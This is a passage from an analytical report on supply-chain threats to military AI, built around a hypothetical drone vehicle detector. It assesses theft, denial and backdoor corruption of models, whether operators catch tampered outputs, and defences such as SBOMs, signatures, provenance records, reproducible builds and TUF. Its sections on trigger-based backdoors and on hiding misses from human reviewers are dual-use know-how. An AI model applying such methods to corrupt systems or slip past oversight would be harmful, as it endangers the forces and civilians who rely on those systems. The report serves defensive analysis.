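| Viasat, February 2022 | Subcontractor's VPN, then the servers that control the modems | 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline; Ukrainian forces lost a backup link | Russia's GRU, according to Western governments | Strong for the attack; disputed for military harm | None reported |
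| "1001", July 2025 | The developers' distribution servers | Short pause in converting drones | Unclaimed; Ukraine suspected | The developers' own statements | None reported |
| Artillery app, 2014–16 | Altered copy on military forums | Could reveal soldiers' locations | GRU, according to CrowdStrike | Good for the spyware; weak for any lost guns | None reported |
| Alpine Quest, April 2025 | Altered copy from a false Telegram channel | Could reveal locations and steal files | None | Good for the spyware; number of victims unknown | None reported |
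| Huntington Ingalls, early 2017 | Access held by a service provider | Possible entry to a subsidiary; no confirmed theft | Chinese intelligence | Unnamed sources; the company denies it | None reported |
| F-16 jammers, March 2025 | Supplier suspended updates | No new radar data for about eight days | US government decision, not an attack | Good for the pause; no confirmed military harm | None reported |

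None of the five attacks has been shown to involve altering a genuine release before the vendor sent it out. The Viasat and "1001" attackers came closest, since they reached the servers that delivered software to the devices. That access let them disable equipment or stop deliveries without the patience the SolarWinds attackers needed.

### Attacks on defence suppliers in 2026

The public cases from 2026 mostly concern spying on defence companies. *Battlefield innovation drives surge in cyber attacks on defence contractors* (Page, 2026) summarises a Google report that found Russian groups were targeting drone makers and their suppliers. One suspected Russian group had been imitating defence contractors in five European countries since January 2025 to steal logins. Other states' hackers approached employees with false job offers. Chinese groups had carried out more intrusions at defence and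 aerospace companies over two years than groups from any other country.

Google's researchers describe attempts to steal research, disrupt production and learn how new weapons work. An intruder who breaks into a drone maker's network to copy its designs may also be able to reach its build system and tamper with its software. But none of the reported cases involves an altered weapon or update.

Attackers also target AI developers. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, published in August 2026, found that hackers linked to North Korea had poisoned 131 packages for AI frameworks. There is no known link between these packages and a military system.

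### No public case of an altered military AI model

There is no public record of anyone altering an AI model in a military system through its supply chain. It may not have happened. Attackers have had easier ways to get what they wanted, such as stealing files or erasing modems, and a backdoor in a model is useful only if the model is in service and the trigger appears in its input.

Secrecy is another possible explanation. Paulus points out that attacks on military targets often stay unpublished, and assumes that some publicly known incidents also had an undisclosed military side. An armed force that admitted to a compromised targeting model would tell its enemy that the attack had worked and that the backdoor had been found.

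The way the known attacks came to light supports her argument. The Viasat attack became public because thousands of civilians lost their internet connection. Security companies revealed the two altered apps, journalists named Huntington Ingalls, and the volunteer developers of "1001" had to warn hundreds of service centres. The armed force concerned was not the first to disclose any of these cases. Ukraine did announce in 2022 that Russian hackers had targeted Delta, its battlefield coordination platform, but officials said they had stopped that attack during its preparation. Governments have more reason to publicise an attack they have defeated than one that succeeded.

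An altered model would also be harder to notice than a disabled modem. If the hypothetical drone detector missed a vehicle, its operator would probably blame the weather, the camera or an ordinary error.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much can be inferred from the lack of public cases. Suppose that the victim of an attack on a military model has a 30% chance of discovering it, and that a discovered attack has a 20% chance of becoming public. Each attack then has a 6% chance of becoming public. If attacks are independent, the chance that none of n attacks becomes public is 0.94^n, which is 94% for one attack, 54% for ten and about 5% for 50.

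The percentages are invented, but with any similar figures, the lack of public cases is fairly good evidence against dozens of such attacks having happened and almost no evidence against one or two. The evidence is weaker still if a backdoor in a model is harder to find than the 30% figure implies.

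## What a compromised component could do inside an AI-enabled defence system

There is no public case to study, so the possible effects of tampering with a military AI system have to be inferred from how such systems work and from attacks on other software. The hypothetical drone detector is a useful example because its parts are ordinary. Everything below about the detector is inference unless a named source reports an experiment or an incident.

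An attacker could use a compromised component to steal information, to make the detector fail at a chosen moment, or to make it give a wrong answer about a chosen object.

### Theft

Stealing files takes the least preparation, because the attacker doesn't have to understand the detector or even know that the victim makes one. Any package that runs on a machine with valuable files can copy them, as the fake torchtriton package did in 2022.

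The vendor's training server is the best place to steal data from, because it holds the military imagery and may well be connected to the internet. Code on the drone can read the live video and the drone's position and launch point, but it has to send this data over the radio link to the ground station, which may have no outside connection.

The drone's operator would see nothing unusual. An administrator at the vendor might notice a server contacting an unfamiliar address, though the cPGuard attacker apparently avoided this by sending stolen data to the vendor's own server.

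Images and positions lose value as units move, but a copy of the weights stays useful for as long as the force uses the model. Together with the settings files, it shows which vehicles the detector can recognise. Smith and Ingram explain that someone with full knowledge of a model can calculate small changes to an input that make the model answer wrongly. An enemy with the weights could test paint and netting against the stolen copy until it no longer detected their vehicles. That would give them much of the benefit of a backdoor without altering the force's system.

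Smith and Ingram also describe experiments that reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial-recognition model. It is unclear whether anyone could recover classified imagery from a vehicle detector in this way.

An enemy may be able to get a model's weights without using the supply chain, because small drones often crash or get shot down over enemy positions. Unless the vendor has encrypted the weights well, the enemy can copy them from the wreckage.

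### Denial

An attacker could make the detector fail by altering a single release of almost any code that runs on the drone, such as one of the Python packages or the runtime. The hidden code needs a condition that it can check without outside help, such as a date. The change can be as small as the faulty data file that caused the CrowdStrike outage.

Hidden code could impair the detector without crashing it. Smith and Ingram list slowing a system down and flooding it with false positives among the aims of attackers who target AI. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second and the detector examines ten frames per second, so the drone moves two metres between frames. If hidden code cut the rate to one frame every five seconds, the drone would travel 100 metres between frames and could pass a vehicle without the detector examining it.

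A backdoor in the weights could also make the detector useless, although a few lines of ordinary code could do the same with less work. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* describes an earlier attack, Detector Collapse, in which a single backdoor can make a detector miss objects, mislabel them and report objects that aren't there, across a whole scene.

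An operator would immediately notice a frozen screen or many false boxes, but wouldn't know the cause. Jeans, reporting for Reuters, describes a US Navy test off California in which a drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Jeans presents this as one of several setbacks in the programme, not as an attack, but a deliberate fault could have looked the same.

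The harm from a compromised detector depends on whether a person can take over its job. A reconnaissance operator can switch the detector off and watch the video unaided, but no one can take over from a drone that relies on its model to steer the final approach after jamming has cut its radio link.

### Corruption

A corrupted detector keeps working but gives wrong answers about particular objects. An attacker could cause this with a backdoor in the weights, planted by altering the published model, the fine-tuning data or the vendor's finished copy. Somebody would then have to put the trigger on the right vehicles, and it would have to work at the drone's viewing distances and angles. The attacker would therefore have to coordinate people in the supply chain with troops in the field, possibly years later.

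An attacker could instead alter the ordinary code around the model. Smith and Ingram note that a compromised library could add noise to images before the model receives them, either during development or on the deployed system. The attacker could limit the noise to images of a chosen area, so nobody would have to mark the vehicles. This would be less precise, because the detector would also miss other vehicles there.

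If the detector misses a vehicle, a convoy may pass unreported. If it marks a civilian lorry as military, the lorry may come under fire, and the force that fired will get the blame. If it reports objects that aren't there, the force could waste ammunition and flights on them.

The operator would see ordinary video with one vehicle unmarked or wrongly marked. If the tampering affects only the model's copy of the video, an attentive operator could still spot the vehicle.

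### What a learned model adds to the threat

Every detector makes mistakes, and a deliberate miss looks like any other. Even several misses together may not reveal tampering. Suppose a detector normally misses 6% of vehicles, and it marks none of the five in an enemy unit. If the misses were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 0.06^5, or less than one in a million. But they aren't independent if the vehicles are under the same netting in the same fog, so ordinary error could still explain them. The misses would also go unnoticed unless someone later found out that the vehicles were there.

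People are also more forgiving of mistakes they can explain. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that marked people near railway tracks. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average rating was 95 when the AI found everyone, 66 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain view.

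An attacker could therefore reduce suspicion by hiding only distant or partly covered vehicles. But the AI lost 29 points even for understandable misses. Müller's participants had the original picture beside the marked one and were looking for the AI's mistakes, whereas a drone operator is looking for vehicles.

A learned model also makes the cause harder to trace. An engineer can search a suspect package for the instruction that discards a detection, but the model's weights contain no such instruction.

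Retraining adds to the problem because it makes changes routine. When a vendor updates a program, a reviewer can compare the old and new code line by line. A retrained model may differ from the previous version in nearly every weight, so comparing the two wouldn't show which changes were malicious. The security consultant Hannan-Jones (2026), in *Trust in code*, warns that a three-month-old audit is of little use if the software has changed ten times since. She thinks a tampered update could weaken a military system without any obvious failure in the platform.

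Smith and Ingram point out that attackers can also feed misleading inputs into the data used to update a deployed model. If a force retrains its detector on its own drone video, the enemy can influence that data by choosing what to leave in view. The enemy would still have to fool the people who label the images.

An attacker does not have to touch the model. According to Smith and Ingram, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the attacker has access. Someone who already controls a package on the drone can suppress detections without training a backdoor or testing triggers. But if a force reviews code carefully and accepts models without checking them, an attack is easier to hide in the weights, so better code review could push a capable attacker towards them.

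### One flaw in 200 drones

Suppose a force flies 200 drones on each mission, and each has a 1% chance of failing independently of the others, for example because of a loose cable. About two will fail on an average mission. More than ten will fail on only about seven missions in a million.

Now suppose that the only fault is a flaw in the drones' shared software, which disables every drone on 1% of missions. The average is still two failures per mission, but 99 out of 100 missions have no failures, and in the other all 200 drones fail.

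| Cause of failure | Average failures per mission | Chance that more than ten fail | Chance that all 200 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 2 | About 0.0007% | Practically zero |
| One flaw shared by all | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Two versions of the software, 100 drones each, with separate flaws | 2 | About 2% | 0.01% |

Testing could make the fleet with the shared flaw look more reliable than the one with independent faults. In 50 test missions, the independent faults would cause about 100 failures, which engineers could study, while the shared flaw would have a 61% chance of not appearing. An attacker makes this worse, because they can choose a trigger that will occur on the first day of a war but not in any test.

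Using two versions of the software makes a total loss much less likely but partial losses more frequent. The force also has to pay for two products, which may contain the same packages or the same published vision model. Updating half the fleet first gives similar protection, but only against a flaw that is new in that release.

The trigger condition also determines how many drones fail together. A date could disable all 200 at once. A pattern painted on a vehicle would affect only the drones that see it, and with some backdoors those drones would still find everything else.

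Shared failures have already happened by accident. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Navy test in August 2025 in which a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour because they all depended on that one network.

Shared software may have caused another incident. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes Navy drone boats that rejected their inputs and went idle during an attempt to launch 30 of them in May 2025. Crews were still towing boats ashore at nine the next morning. The boats used autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, but the post does not establish that the software caused the failure.

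### Whether an operator would catch a tampered output

Recent experiments suggest that human review, which armed forces often cite in response to concerns about faulty AI, catches many wrong recommendations but far from all of them.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from serving personnel. Thirty-six active-duty personnel trained for the job searched sonar images of the seabed for threats while software circled possible targets. They stayed awake for about 24 hours and, depending on the session, accepted 21% to 27% of the false circles and rejected 17% to 22% of the correct ones. They found about 79% of the main targets with or without the software. Nobody had tampered with the software, and the researchers keep its error rates secret.

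Future officers did better in an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In the experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the algorithm's advice was wrong on the easier pictures, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education.

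The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The public survey is also from 2022 and the cadets' survey from 2025, and people learned a lot about AI in between.

People did much worse in a simulated drone flight when the AI helping them was wrong. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, gave 17 volunteers a virtual-reality view from a drone in poor visibility and asked them to pick out targets on the ground. The colour of an aiming mark showed what an AI had decided. When the mark appeared immediately and was right, the volunteers answered correctly 87.1% of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to 50.2%, close to chance, even though they knew the AI was imperfect.

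When a slower AI was wrong, the volunteers answered correctly 61.1% of the time. The delay may have given them time to form their own view, but the slower AI was also more accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. West Point's cadets also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may be one reason they resisted it better. A force could have its operators look first and show them the detector's boxes afterwards, though it would lose some of the speed it bought the detector for.

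Adding more reviewers may help less than expected. Baker and colleagues combined their volunteers' answers into simulated teams of eight. When the fast AI gave wrong cues, the teams reached only 74%, which the researchers attribute to everyone making the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are probably part of the reason, but a simple vote among people who are right half the time wouldn't help much even if their mistakes were independent. A second operator of the drone detector who sees the same false box is not an independent check.

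Explaining the machine's advice may not help much either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's steering advice in 75.3% of trials where it was right and 56.6% of trials where it was wrong. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed its bad advice.

A backdoored detector could be harder to distrust than an inaccurate one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A well-made backdoor leaves normal accuracy intact, so an operator may have months of good experience with the detector before the backdoor hides anything.

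These experiments mostly tested wrong advice, whereas the most likely corruption of the drone detector is a missing box. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether people fail to act when the system gives no prompt. The sonar software missed some real targets, but the 79% overall success rate combines those with the targets it circled. Smith and colleagues raise the concern that operators may stop searching because they assume the software has marked everything.

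Research on intelligence analysis has a similar gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI use. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a very small test in which expert reviewers accepted deceptive threat reports as genuine about as often as they accepted authentic ones.

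A force could measure how often its operators overlook vehicles that the detector fails to mark by having analysts search a sample of recorded video without the detector's boxes, then comparing their findings with the operators'. This would catch a backdoor only if the sample included a vehicle with the trigger.

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Paulus's point that bribery or physical attack is often easier than hacking applies strongly to a small reconnaissance drone. An enemy can shoot it down, jam its radio link or hide vehicles from it under trees without years of preparation.

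A hidden function may also disappear before anyone uses it. The vendor might replace the altered package, switch to a newer vision model or retrain the old one in a way that weakens the backdoor. If each monthly update has a 10% chance of removing the function, the function has a 28% chance of lasting a year and about a 2% chance of lasting three. An attacker who still has access to the build system can put it back, but risks getting caught each time.

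Using the backdoor may also expose it. If the force records its drone video, investigators can look for what the vehicles the model left unmarked had in common. They can then search other models for the same backdoor or go back to an older version. If the whole fleet failed, an investigation would begin within hours.

The attack may not work. *BadDet+* describes earlier backdoor attacks on object detectors as having limited practical effect. Its own attack is more robust, but a military attacker would have to rely on it in weather and terrain that no experiment covered, without being able to test it on the real system first.

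### When a state would still invest

These objections are weaker in peacetime, when a state can't destroy another country's equipment without starting a war. It can still prepare to disable that equipment, and it has years to do so. Bribery is still an alternative, but it requires finding someone with the right access who is willing to betray their employer.

The supply chain also becomes more attractive to attackers when direct routes are well defended. Zeniewski, in *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security*, writes that large military drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper generally have better encryption and data links than consumer models, but can still be compromised through their firmware updates, ground stations or supply chains.

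A malicious function that works only once can be worth the effort if it is used at the right moment. The attack on Viasat's modems came on the first day of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when even a short loss of communications might have mattered. An attacker could exploit a flaw shared by 200 drones in a similar way, whereas a bribed technician might be able to disable only a few. If the failure looked like an ordinary software fault, the victim might also hesitate to blame anyone.

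An update is less likely to remove a malicious function from equipment that changes slowly. A ground station's operating-system image or a maintenance program may stay in service for years while the detector's model changes many times. An attacker who wanted lasting access would probably target one of these rather than the model's weights.

The state may already be inside the vendor's network to steal designs. Preparing sabotage then takes much less extra work, although the sabotage puts a useful source of intelligence at risk. A spy service would probably keep stealing for as long as it could and use the access for sabotage only in a war or a serious crisis.

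On these grounds, the most likely use of a compromised component is theft, followed by denial. A backdoor in the weights is the least likely for now, because it needs the most preparation and an attacker with the necessary access can usually do similar damage with ordinary code. A backdoor would be more worthwhile against a weapon that selects targets without an operator, since nobody would be watching the video for a vehicle the model had missed.

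## Technical checks on software and models before they run

Most technical checks compare a file with a reference, such as a list of parts, an earlier copy, a vendor's key or a second build. They detect changes an attacker made after the reference was created but miss earlier ones.

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) usually lists each component's name, version, supplier and hash. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models and datasets. A program generates the list by reading the project's lockfiles or searching the finished product for packages it recognises. The customer then compares the list with public records of vulnerable or malicious packages.

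A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists components without checking them for tampering, so an SBOM for the tampered Orion update would have looked the same as one for a clean update. The list becomes useful once somebody has discovered a problem. In December 2021, a severe flaw was disclosed in Log4j, a logging library used in thousands of Java products. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. With accurate SBOMs, the department could have found the affected products by searching a database, though it would still have had to patch them.

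Many software bills of materials (SBOMs) are inaccurate. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools produced inconsistent lists for the same projects and left out dependencies. The researchers also found ways an attacker can write a project's dependency files so that the generators misread them and omit a package. One of the four tools was Trivy, the scanner through which attackers later reached LiteLLM.

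Suppose the SBOM for the drone detector covers 450 of its 500 packages. If a newly discovered malicious package is equally likely to be any of the 500, a search of the SBOM has a one in ten chance of missing it and wrongly clearing the product. The missing packages, such as compiled C libraries bundled inside a Python package, may also be the hardest to find by other means.

NCSC-NZ describes AIBOMs as still emerging. Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate their value with LAION-5B, a public dataset behind many image generators. In December 2023 researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and nobody could list all the models derived from it. A force without AIBOMs would have the same difficulty identifying every model derived from a poisoned set of vehicle images.

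Model cards, which are descriptions written by a model's publisher, are in wide use. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. Publishers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations and evaluation were among the least often filled in. A card is only the publisher's own account, so an attacker could write a thorough one.

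Figures on SBOM adoption are old and mostly come from surveys. In a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations in 2021, 47% said they produced or used SBOMs. The share is probably higher now, but it doesn't measure whether the SBOMs are complete or whether anyone consults them.

### Pinned hashes and signatures

A lockfile can record a hash for each package as well as its version. Before installing a package, the package manager hashes the downloaded file and rejects it if the result doesn't match. This would have stopped the false torchtriton package for anyone who had pinned the hash of the real one.

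However, the vendor takes the hash from whatever copy it has. If it had pinned the backdoored version of XZ Utils, the package manager would have installed the backdoor every time. NCSC-NZ similarly warns that hashes and signatures for datasets and models verify a file only against its source, so they do not detect changes someone made before publishing it.

Pinning also leaves a gap specific to AI. Cesarano and Monperrus describe dependencies that no package manager tracks, such as a set of fine-tuned weights that works only with one exact base model. Even if every file in the drone detector had the right hash, the combination could still be wrong, for example if the settings were made for last month's weights.

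A signature adds evidence about who approved the file. For a model, the signature has to cover the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this that signs a list of hashes for all the files in a model's folder.

Few publishers sign their packages unless the registry requires it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that signatures were nearly universal on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires them, and rare on PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face.

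Some signing systems also enter every signature in a public log. A vendor that monitors the log can detect the use of a stolen key by spotting signatures it did not make. The log would not have helped SolarWinds, because the company signed that release itself and expected to see the signature.

### Old equipment and 1024-bit RSA keys

A signature's security also depends on the mathematics behind it. RSA, one of the most common methods, uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. The signer puts the file's hash into a block of fixed size, fills the rest with standard padding, and performs a calculation that requires the private key. Anyone can check the result with the public key. Someone who finds the two primes by factoring the public number can calculate the private key and sign anything.

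On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two results on 1024-bit keys, an old size that modern systems rarely use. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that AI agents found the results under human guidance, with cryptographers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria.

In September, a group forged an RSA signature without finding the private key, in an experiment covered in TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*. According to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, the attack took five months and 1,380 core-years (a core-year is the work of one processor core for a year). DeepMind's agents repeated that group's attack on the same key with 391 core-years, in 3.2 days of computing. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation rather than new mathematics.

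The attack works only if the signing service first signs about four billion values that the attacker chooses. At 1,000 signatures a second, that would take 46 days, and a vendor that issues one update a month ought to notice. DeepMind used a software imitation of a signing device, so its test did not have to evade monitoring.

The service must also accept data that the attacker has prepared. DeepMind found that padding stops making the attack harder once the attacker controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes. But a signer normally inserts only a short hash, such as the common 32-byte SHA-256 hash. For that case DeepMind estimates its new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous one, but nobody has run it on keys of realistic size. If the signing device calculates the hash itself, the attack as described does not work. DeepMind has therefore not shown that an attacker can forge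 an ordinary signed update this way.

The other result reduces the computation needed to factor many 1024-bit keys together, because one large preparatory calculation serves them all. That calculation takes about as much computation as cracking one key. WATTBA estimates that each additional key then takes about one-thirtieth of the computation required by earlier methods for cracking keys in bulk. This is also an estimate, because nobody has implemented the method.

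Factoring is the greater worry for old military equipment, because the attacker needs only the public key, which every device contains. Antipov reports an estimate that factoring the test key directly would take 500,000 to a million core-years. On 300,000 cores, the most that DeepMind used, that would take between 1.7 and 3.3 years, which is within a large state's means. The public factoring record is also getting closer to the test key's size. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September.

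NIST, the US standards agency, has long barred new 1024-bit signatures but still allows people to check old ones. That is reasonable for an archive whose owner knows when each file arrived, but a radio or missile launcher that accepts updates can't distinguish an old signature from one that an enemy forged yesterday. An enemy with the private key would still have to deliver the file, but the device's check would no longer reject the file.

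If the device keeps its public key in rewritable memory, the vendor can use the old key to sign one last update that installs a longer key. If the key is fixed in a chip, the force may need new hardware. Until it has that hardware, the force could check a stronger signature on each update using a modern computer, and let only trusted staff load the update. There seems to be no public count of military devices that still depend on such keys.

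Newer equipment is less vulnerable. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, although TechSpot notes that the forgery technique lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found no expert with evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

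The NSA still wants classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's December guidance accepts 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. A presidential order from June requires post-quantum signatures on the most important systems by 2031.

In the past month, Anthropic published theoretical work that it said lowers long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum signatures meant to replace current ones. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in its standards. A buyer who wants to avoid lattices could use hash-based signatures, which depend only on the strength of a hash function. The NSA recommended them for software and firmware in 2022.

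### Records of how a file was made

A provenance record documents where a file came from and how it was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a scheme that Google proposed in 2021, grades how far a customer can rely on such records. The first build level requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate each build from the others and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own scripts.

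Torres-Arias and colleagues (2019) designed *in-toto* to cover the whole software supply chain. The project's owner signs a plan that names each step and who may perform it. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. The customer then checks that the output of each step matches the input of the next, so a file replaced between steps causes a mismatch.

The SolarWinds attackers swapped in malicious code during a build step. A build server that kept accurate records would still have listed the correct source repository and the hash of the program it produced, all with valid signatures, so the records would not have revealed the swap. SLSA's third level might have helped more. If every build had started on a fresh machine, the attackers' tool would not have survived from one build to the next, and they would have had to compromise the build service itself.

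Checking provenance would have been more useful against the XZ backdoor, because the release archive contained a script that the repository lacked. A Linux distribution that accepted only archives generated automatically from the repository would not have received the script. Tan could have added the script to the repository instead, but other people might have seen it there.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither SLSA nor *in-toto* can represent the history of an AI model. A model may descend from several other models and datasets owned by different organisations, and repeating the training does not give the same result. Even the data is hard to record, since a supplier can change how it cleans its images without announcing a new version. The drone vendor could document its own fine-tuning, but would have to rely on the original developers' claims about everything before that.

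Adoption is growing from a low base. According to PyPI's review of 2025, about 17% of uploads had a signed record of this kind.

### Rebuilding and comparing

A customer with the source code can test a vendor's claim more directly with a reproducible build, if the developers have removed harmless differences between builds, such as the time of the build or the order in which the machine read the files.

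Reproducible builds are practical for much ordinary software. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes.* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) reports rebuilding more than 700,000 packages from versions of one large Linux collection dating from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% of the rebuilt packages matched the originals exactly, depending on the version, and the share tended to rise over time.

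Rebuilding the software on an independent machine would have exposed the Orion backdoor, but it would have worked less well for XZ Utils. Everyone who built the library from the release archive would have got the same backdoored result, so only a comparison with a build from the repository would have revealed a difference.

NCSC-NZ recommends reproducible builds for models, saying that users can recreate the final model from its components and check it with a hash. But Cesarano and Monperrus argue that trained weights can't be reproduced bit for bit, so a matching hash reveals nothing about their training. They are right about the way developers normally train models.

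The advice is still useful for later steps, such as converting a file from one format to another. Cesarano and Monperrus note that this usually gives identical results. An army could therefore repeat the conversion of the drone's model to confirm that it was made from the vendor's fine-tuned weights, but this would not show what had gone into those weights.

### When the compiler adds the backdoor

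Rebuilding is a reliable check only if the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, has not been tampered with. Paul Karger and Roger Schell questioned this assumption in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), a study for the US Air Force, which was considering the Multics operating system for computers shared by people with different security clearances. They broke into Multics and planted backdoors, which they called trap doors. They also described how a backdoor in the compiler could insert backdoors into other programs and into later versions of the compiler itself. They warned the Air Force that an attacker could tamper with software during its development or distribution.

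Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to build such a compiler in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He credited the idea to an Air Force report on Multics. First he changed the compiler's source so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the source would have seen that change, so he added a second, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself.

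Thompson then compiled this version once and deleted both changes from the source, but the compiler he had already built put them back into every new compiler built with it. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." By that standard, nobody could trust the drone detector or almost any other modern program.

Real attacks on compilers have been simpler. In 2015 attackers distributed altered copies of Xcode, Apple's development software, to Chinese programmers. The copies inserted malicious code into the programmers' apps but did not reproduce themselves as Thompson's compiler did.

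David Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin. Suppose a force wants to check compiler A, which its makers say they built from a certain source using A itself. It takes these steps:

1. Compile A's source with the second compiler, B. The new program should behave like A, but its bytes will differ because B translates code differently.
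2. Use the new program to compile A's source again.
3. Compare the result with the original A.

If A has not been tampered with, the two files should be identical, because the program from the first step implements A's source and should therefore compile that source exactly as an untampered A would. If A contains Thompson's attack and B contains nothing that hides it, the files will differ. B need not be perfect and can even contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this comparison. In his thesis, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and used it to detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

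The method needs the compiler's complete source and a build that gives the same output every time, so a customer can't use it on a closed-source compiler. It shows only that the compiler matches its source, so the comparison will still succeed if the source contains a backdoor.

Models have a similar weak point in the tools that convert them to run on particular chips. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed in the laboratory that a tampered tool can add a backdoor during conversion, even when the training data and original weights contain nothing malicious. The drone vendor uses a conversion tool for every monthly update. It could convert each model with a second, independent tool and compare the results, but the two tools would probably round slightly differently, so the vendor would have to compare the models' answers instead of their bytes. That comparison would reveal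 the backdoor only if the test images included the trigger.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

An ordinary updater trusts one key, so whoever steals it can sign anything. The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010), divides the work between four roles:

| Role | What its signature covers | Attack it helps to stop |
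|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys the other roles may use | Permanent control through a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | A replaced file |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the file lists belong together | A mixture of old and new releases |
| Timestamp | The latest snapshot, with an early expiry date | A server that hides new updates |

The updater records the version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones, so an attacker cannot get it to install an old release with a known flaw. The timestamp key has to be online because it is used to sign so often, but the root key can be kept offline in a safe.

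A role can also require signatures from several keys. If each of three keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and an attacker needs two, the chance of an attacker getting enough keys that year falls to about 0.03%. This assumes the thefts are independent. If an administrator kept all three keys on the same machine, the chance would be close to 1% again.

The cPGuard attacker sent out fake updates after taking an access key for the vendor's storage. An updater that required a signature from an offline TUF key would have rejected them. But TUF would not have stopped SolarWinds' altered update, because the company would have signed it with the right keys.

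Uptane, developed with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts TUF for cars, which contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers. It uses two servers. The image repository holds every approved file, signed with offline keys. The director selects the files each vehicle should install, based on a signed report of what the vehicle already has, and signs the selection with online keys. A computer that performs the full check installs a file only if the signed information from both servers matches.

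A drone fleet could use the same arrangement, with the vendor running the image repository and the army running the director. An attacker who took over the army's server could still give drones a bad combination of genuine files, but could not add a new file. The least powerful computers may check only the director's signature, so they would not have this protection.

Expiry dates are a problem on isolated networks. If a timestamp expires after a day and the courier comes once a month, the equipment will reject every delivery. The force can allow a longer period, but that gives an attacker more time to hide an urgent fix. The equipment also needs a reliable clock, since an attacker who can turn the clock back can make an expired file look current.

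### Staged release and limited permissions

In a staged release, a vendor sends an update to a few machines and continues only if they keep working. This works well against obvious faults such as CrowdStrike's faulty file, which would have crashed the first machines within minutes. The company introduced staged delivery for such files after the outage. Staged release is much less effective against a backdoor that stays dormant at first, as Orion's did.

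The force also needs to be able to roll back to the previous version. This conflicts with TUF's protection, because an updater that rejects old versions will also reject the last good one. To get around this, the vendor can sign the old code again under a higher version number. A device can also keep the previous release in a separate part of its memory until the new one has passed its tests. However, an attacker might try to make a security fix fail those tests so that the device returns to the vulnerable version.

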